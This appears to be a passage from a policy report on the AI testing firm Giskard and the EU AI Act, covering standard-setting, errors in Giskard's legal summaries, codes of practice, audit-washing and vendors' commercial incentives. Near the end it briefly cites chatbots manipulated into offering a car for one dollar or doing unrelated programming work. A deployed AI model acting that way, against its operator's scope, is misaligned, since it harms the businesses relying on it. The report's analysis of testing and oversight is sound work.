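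The Commission's better argument is that it checks the work. Seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as observers without a vote. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found several faults, including problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements. In the final review, officials use a checklist to confirm that tests are reproducible and that requirements are clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices. The Commission's treatment of ISO/IEC 42001 and the cybersecurity draft suggests that it is willing to reject work. Reviewers can catch a vague requirement this way, but they are less likely to notice that a group of companies has chosen the test method that suits them.

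The European Ombudsman's decision of 25 November, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), finds no maladministration and accepts that the standards undergo a meaningful review. It also encourages the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency and suggests how. The decision does not oblige CEN and CENELEC to publish a list of members.

### What a testing company could gain

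A company that sells tests could benefit from a standard that requires them, whether or not the company helped write the standard. This is an inference from how standards work, and there is no record of Giskard pursuing such an advantage.

The most obvious gain for Giskard would be more demand for its tests. If the accuracy and robustness standard required providers to attack their chatbots in long conversations and report the failure rate, every provider that wanted the presumption of conformity for robustness would have to run such tests. Giskard's scan already produces them. The company could sell the standard's test list as a ready-made package, and there would be much less doubt about whether the tests were the right ones.

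A member of the working group would also see drafts before the public enquiry, when outsiders first see them, and could start building the required tests months before its competitors. Hub France IA similarly tells companies that by taking part through AFNOR they can anticipate how the rules will work in practice and help to define them.

The third possible gain is influence over the method. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting, told Corporate Europe Observatory that drafting often begins with an open call for contributions, and that companies with an existing internal policy can set the framework for the draft. A vendor with a finished catalogue of tests would be in a similar position.

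A testing standard could also work against Giskard. If the bias standard required providers to compare error rates between groups, a bank would have to do this for its credit-scoring model, but Giskard no longer develops tools for such models. Competitors could build the required tests from the published text, and large providers could run them without buying anything.

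## Giskard's commentary on the Act and the dispute over selling compliance

Between May 2023 and July 2024, Giskard published articles on four stages of the AI Act's passage into law: a vote in the European Parliament, the provisional agreement of December 2023, the member states' approval in February 2024 and publication in the Official Journal. Giskard credits Javier Canales Luna with writing the first three articles and a white paper, *Regulating LLMs*.

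The articles mostly explain the law and seldom argue about it. According to the summary in Giskard's *All Knowledge*, the May 2023 article links Parliament's faster pace to the new risks from ChatGPT and similar tools. In December, Giskard described the main dispute in the negotiations, which was over foundation models (now called general-purpose models). Most of Parliament wanted strict rules for them, while France, Germany and Italy preferred to let the industry regulate itself. Canales Luna did not take a side, but he came closest when he warned that easing the requirements for high-risk systems could make harm more likely.

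The February 2024 article lists eight features of the text that member states had just approved, including the exemptions for narrow procedural tasks and the new European AI Office. Giskard also uses this legal summary to advertise, linking to its own "best-in-class risk management software" under the duty to manage risks. The last article, *The EU AI Act published in the EU Official Journal* (Mercado, 2024), is a short list of dates that refers readers to the white paper for details. The white paper covers the classification of general-purpose models, their providers' duties, the rules for high-risk systems, and advice for companies that build on somebody else's model.

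The three articles from December 2023 onwards all end with an offer of Giskard's services. In two of them, Giskard tells readers to get ready to be "fully compliant" with the Act by looking at its product, though no testing product can deliver full compliance. Giskard still makes a similar claim. b2match's *Giskard*, the company's profile on a site where companies look for research partners, offers "AI Act conformity assessment tooling" to potential partners in two EU funding calls of 2026. Giskard's tests can supply evidence for a conformity assessment but do not carry it out.

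The founders have spoken more openly about their views in interviews. In *AI and the quality conundrum, with Giskard.AI’s Alexandre Combessie*, which the French cloud company Scaleway published around December 2023, Combessie said that tests data scientists can easily integrate would make regulation possible "without slowing down innovation". Scaleway also wrote that Giskard contributes to setting standards against bias with organisations like AFNOR. This goes further than the membership claim in the EU funding record, but Scaleway does not name a standard or a delegate.

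John-Mathews made a different argument in May 2026, when Giskard was promoting Guards. He told Tech.eu that compliance teams still work with Word documents, spreadsheets and yearly audits, while AI teams update their agents every week. He proposed policy-as-code as a way for companies to govern AI, and did not ask for any change to the Act. He is right that a yearly review cannot keep up with weekly updates, but the Act requires a lot of documents that a provider would still have to write, however good its code.

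### Four statements checked against the law

Canales Luna's December 2023 article concludes that "every AI provider will need to perform tests" to comply. This was wrong at the time. *The EU's Upcoming AI Act* (Behnke and Wais, 2023), a set of lecture slides on the draft law, lists only transparency duties for limited-risk systems and voluntary codes of conduct for low-risk ones. The provisional agreement kept the four risk categories, and the article says that ordinary foundation models would face only transparency measures. Canales Luna also wrote that the requirements would vary by category, so he may have meant that testing would matter to most providers in some way. But his next sentence introduces Giskard's software, and a company with a spam filter could easily have concluded that it needed that software to comply.

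The statement is still wrong. The law firm CMS describes minimal-risk systems as permitted "without any regulatory intervention". Mercado was much more accurate in July 2024, when he wrote that systems outside the high-risk category have only limited transparency duties.

In February 2024 Giskard wrote that providers and deployers of high-risk systems would have to ensure that their employees had enough AI literacy, meaning the skills and knowledge to use AI in an informed way. The old Article 4 in Osborne Clarke's comparison of the two versions shows that the Act, as adopted that June, put this duty on providers and deployers of all AI systems. Unless the wording changed in between, Giskard had misread it. The duty applied from February 2025, so a company that had only a low-risk chatbot and relied on Giskard's article would have missed it.

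The AI literacy duty still covers all systems, but it is now weaker. Companies previously had to ensure, as far as they could, a "sufficient level" of literacy. Since July 2026, they have had to take measures to support the development of literacy, and the European Parliament and Council added that nobody has to guarantee any individual's level.

The same February article says that AI providers will have to appoint a qualified person to oversee their systems in operation, much as companies appoint data protection officers. The adopted Act instead requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it (Article 14), and the deployer to assign those people (Article 26). The Omnibus did not change this division. Because of Giskard's mistake, an employer that buys software to rank applicants might expect the vendor to supply the overseer, when the employer has to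 find one among its own staff.

The fourth statement comes from a recruitment page, Welcome to the Jungle's *Giskard*, which postdates the final vote on the Act in May 2024. It tells job applicants that the Act will regulate "4 high-risk industries": finance, healthcare, public service and infrastructure. The Act has never classified whole industries as high-risk. Credit scoring is high-risk, for example, but the Act expressly excludes fraud detection from that category. The list also omits several areas that were in Annex III then and still are. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) names employment, education and law enforcement among them.

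Giskard's launch pitch on Product Hunt, a site for presenting new software, also warned of fines of up to 6% of revenue, the top rate in the Commission's 2021 draft. That figure soon became outdated, as the December 2023 agreement set rates of 7% for banned practices and 3% for breaches of most other duties. Scaleway still used 6% for high-risk AI after the agreement, although Giskard had by then reported the new rates. Scaleway's figure was twice the rate legislators had agreed for providers of high-risk systems.

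Only some of these errors favour the seller. The claims about testing and fines make the law look stricter than it is, but the literacy claim makes it look milder, and the list of industries would reassure a recruiter who should be preparing. Careless summarising explains this mixture better than a plan to frighten customers would. Legal statements in these articles are still worth checking against the Act, especially since the articles all predate the Omnibus.

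### The codes of practice and the Omnibus

Giskard does not appear to have commented publicly on the Omnibus or on the code of practice for general-purpose AI. It wrote in February 2024 that the law prescribed no concrete method for marking AI-generated content and would probably lead companies to use watermarks. Such marking is now the subject of another voluntary code.

The general-purpose code would be an obvious subject for a testing company. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it in July 2025. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, explains that providers who sign the code can show compliance by following it, but may choose another way. Its chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all providers of general-purpose models. The third chapter, on safety and security, applies only to the most advanced models, those with systemic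 risk.

*From Code to Compliance* (Soder and Prović, 2025) describes the process set out in the safety chapter. A provider sets risk thresholds in advance and then evaluates its model at fixed points during development, using methods such as red teaming and tests of dangerous capabilities. It compares the results with the thresholds and decides whether to release the model, add safeguards or stop. It also sends the EU's AI Office a report when it releases the model or shortly afterwards. In certain circumstances, the provider has to bring in outside evaluators.

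This could create some work for testing firms, but from very few customers. According to Soder and Prović, the code's drafters meant the chapter to cover 5 to 15 providers at any time. The legal threshold for training computation would have covered about 33 models in mid-2025. Soder and Prović see a discrepancy between these figures, but it is smaller than it looks because one provider can have several models above the threshold.

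Google and Mistral have both signed the code, and Giskard counts Google DeepMind and Mistral among its customers. Those relationships could help Giskard sell systemic-risk testing, but that work would differ from most of what it sells now. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the most capable models, with a significant impact on the EU market. Giskard mostly tests for narrower failures, such as whether a bank's assistant can be persuaded to give tax advice.

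### Who gains from overstated duties

The objections to selling compliance concern the trade as a whole, and the research behind them did not examine Giskard. The simplest is that a company selling tests earns more if customers believe the law requires a lot of testing. One example comes from HackerOne, which organises outside hackers to look for security flaws. HackerOne's *The EU’s GPAI Code of Practice Highlights A Security-Centered Approach to AI* argues that the code shows practices like red teaming to be "no longer optional for advanced AI systems". This is true of models with systemic risk under Article 55, but misleading for other systems, because the code is voluntary and its safety chapter doesn't cover them. HackerOne also mentions Adobe, Cloudflare and Zoom as users of its programmes, and none of the three is on the Commission's list of signatories.

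Sellers can also make their case while describing the law accurately. Berger and Shoshani (2026) wrote *The EU AI Act, Explained* for Alice, another company that sells AI safety products. They tell readers plainly that the biggest deadline moved, then point to the rules whose deadlines did not. The emphasis suits Alice, but the facts are right. A free explanation like this is useful to a small company without a lawyer, as long as it is correct.

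The better defence, which doesn't require sellers to exaggerate the law, is that tests find real faults whatever the law requires. Tech.eu reports that users got a Chevrolet dealer's chatbot to agree to sell a $76,000 car for one dollar, and that someone persuaded the ordering assistant of the restaurant chain Chipotle to help with a programming task. Neither chatbot would be high-risk under the Act, so the companies would have had no duty to test for this, but both would have benefited from doing so.

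### When a pass looks like compliance

A company that has passed a test may believe, or tell others, that it has complied with the law. In *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (2022), which gave this problem a name, Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu argue that a weak audit, or one without clear standards, gives false assurance and can provide cover for harmful or illegal practices. The AI Act still lacks clear standards for most kinds of testing.

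A French announcement of December 2026 shows how easily a legal review can be confused with the Act's conformity assessment. In a press release carried by Begeek's *AI Act européen* (2026), the software company Sidetrade reports that its AI products for finance teams passed a "compliance review" (*examen de conformité*). The law firm EY Société d'Avocats carried out the review and confirmed that the products meet the Act's obligations. Such a legal opinion can be sound and useful, but its name closely resembles "conformity assessment", and the European Parliament and Council state in the Omnibus that only designated bodies may carry out external conformity assessments. The requirements for high-risk systems also do not apply yet, and software that helps a company collect its invoices may never fall under them.

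Giskard responds to doubts about what a pass means by pointing to its openness. Combessie told Scaleway that because the company works "in an open-source way", its methods are "transparent and auditable". This is a good answer for the free library, because an engineer can read the code, see which attacks the scan runs and how it evaluates the replies, and decide whether a pass means anything for a given system. Few traditional audits allow that. The argument doesn't extend to Guards' rule pack for the AI Act, which is apparently unpublished and is the product for which Giskard makes its most direct compliance claim.

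Inspecting a test also takes skill and time. Open code protects a buyer no better than closed code if the buyer reads only the grade on the dashboard.

### The customer pays and sets the scope

The buyer of a compliance tool usually decides what it examines. A bank that would rather not know how its assistant handles complaints can leave complaints out of the description Giskard's scan uses to generate tests. Human auditing has a similar problem, because a client can replace a strict auditor the next year.

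New York City's Local Law 144 offers the best evidence of what happens when the regulated company has this much control. Since July 2023, it has required employers that use automated hiring tools to have the tools independently audited every year for racial and gender bias, and to publish the results. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for the required documents from 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to job applicants.

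Those numbers do not prove that the other employers broke the law, which covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human decisions. Employers judge for themselves whether their tools do, so an outsider cannot tell an exempt employer from one that is hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

Nearly all the published audits also reported impact ratios above 0.8, which US discrimination cases often use as a rule of thumb for the lowest acceptable value. An impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group selected most often. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. Wright and colleagues suggest that employers' discretion may explain these good results, since an employer with a poor result could decide that the law did not cover its tool and publish nothing.

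The AI Act partly closes this gap by requiring providers who claim an exemption from the high-risk rules to register their systems, which creates a record. But it does not require providers to publish their test results, and most will assess themselves. Between inspections, it will be hard to tell whether a customer chose easy tests or hard ones.

There is a reasonable case for letting customers set the scope, because they know best what their own system must never do. An outside auditor would not guess that a particular bank forbids its assistant to discuss insurance. John-Mathews's point about speed also supports this approach. If a team releases a new version every week and an auditor comes once a year, the auditor sees about one version in 52. Automated tests can cover all of them, even if the customer has chosen the tests. A sensible arrangement would have the company run its tests on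 every release and an outsider check occasionally whether they are the right ones.

### Demand that lawmakers can move

Companies that sell preparation for a law depend on its deadlines and on the duties it imposes. In July 2024 Mercado told readers that "the countdown to compliance has begun" and gave August 2026 as the date for the main high-risk rules. Lawmakers later postponed that date by sixteen months, and a customer who had bought software to meet it could reasonably have cancelled the subscription in the meantime. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) records that the Commission had also proposed removing the literacy duty from companies, before Parliament secured the softer version. The Commission's proposal would have removed the legal reason for companies to buy literacy courses.

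This gives sellers an interest in what the law requires and when it applies. Giskard acknowledged this in its report to its EU funder. The company's "key needs" for further success, published on CORDIS, include "advocating for supportive regulatory frameworks for AI, including laws and standards", as well as research, finance, patent protection and expansion abroad.

The sentence is weaker evidence of lobbying than it looks, because Giskard's list closely follows the examples in the standard reporting form for EU research projects, which include a supportive framework of regulation and standards. The company may have done little more than fill in the form. The report mentions no meeting with lawmakers and no position on any article, and "supportive" could mean rules that are easy to follow as well as rules that require more testing. Still, Giskard says it needs favourable laws, sells help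 with those laws and explains them to potential customers. It has a commercial interest in all three activities, which is relevant to readers of its articles.

A firm can protect itself from changes to the Act's timetable by selling something customers would want without the Act. Since 2024, Giskard has moved from its compliance platform towards security testing and guardrails. John-Mathews spent most of his interview with Tech.eu on manipulated chatbots and unsafe answers. A bank that buys Guards to stop its agent from deleting files has the same reason to keep it whether the high-risk rules start in 2026 or 2027.
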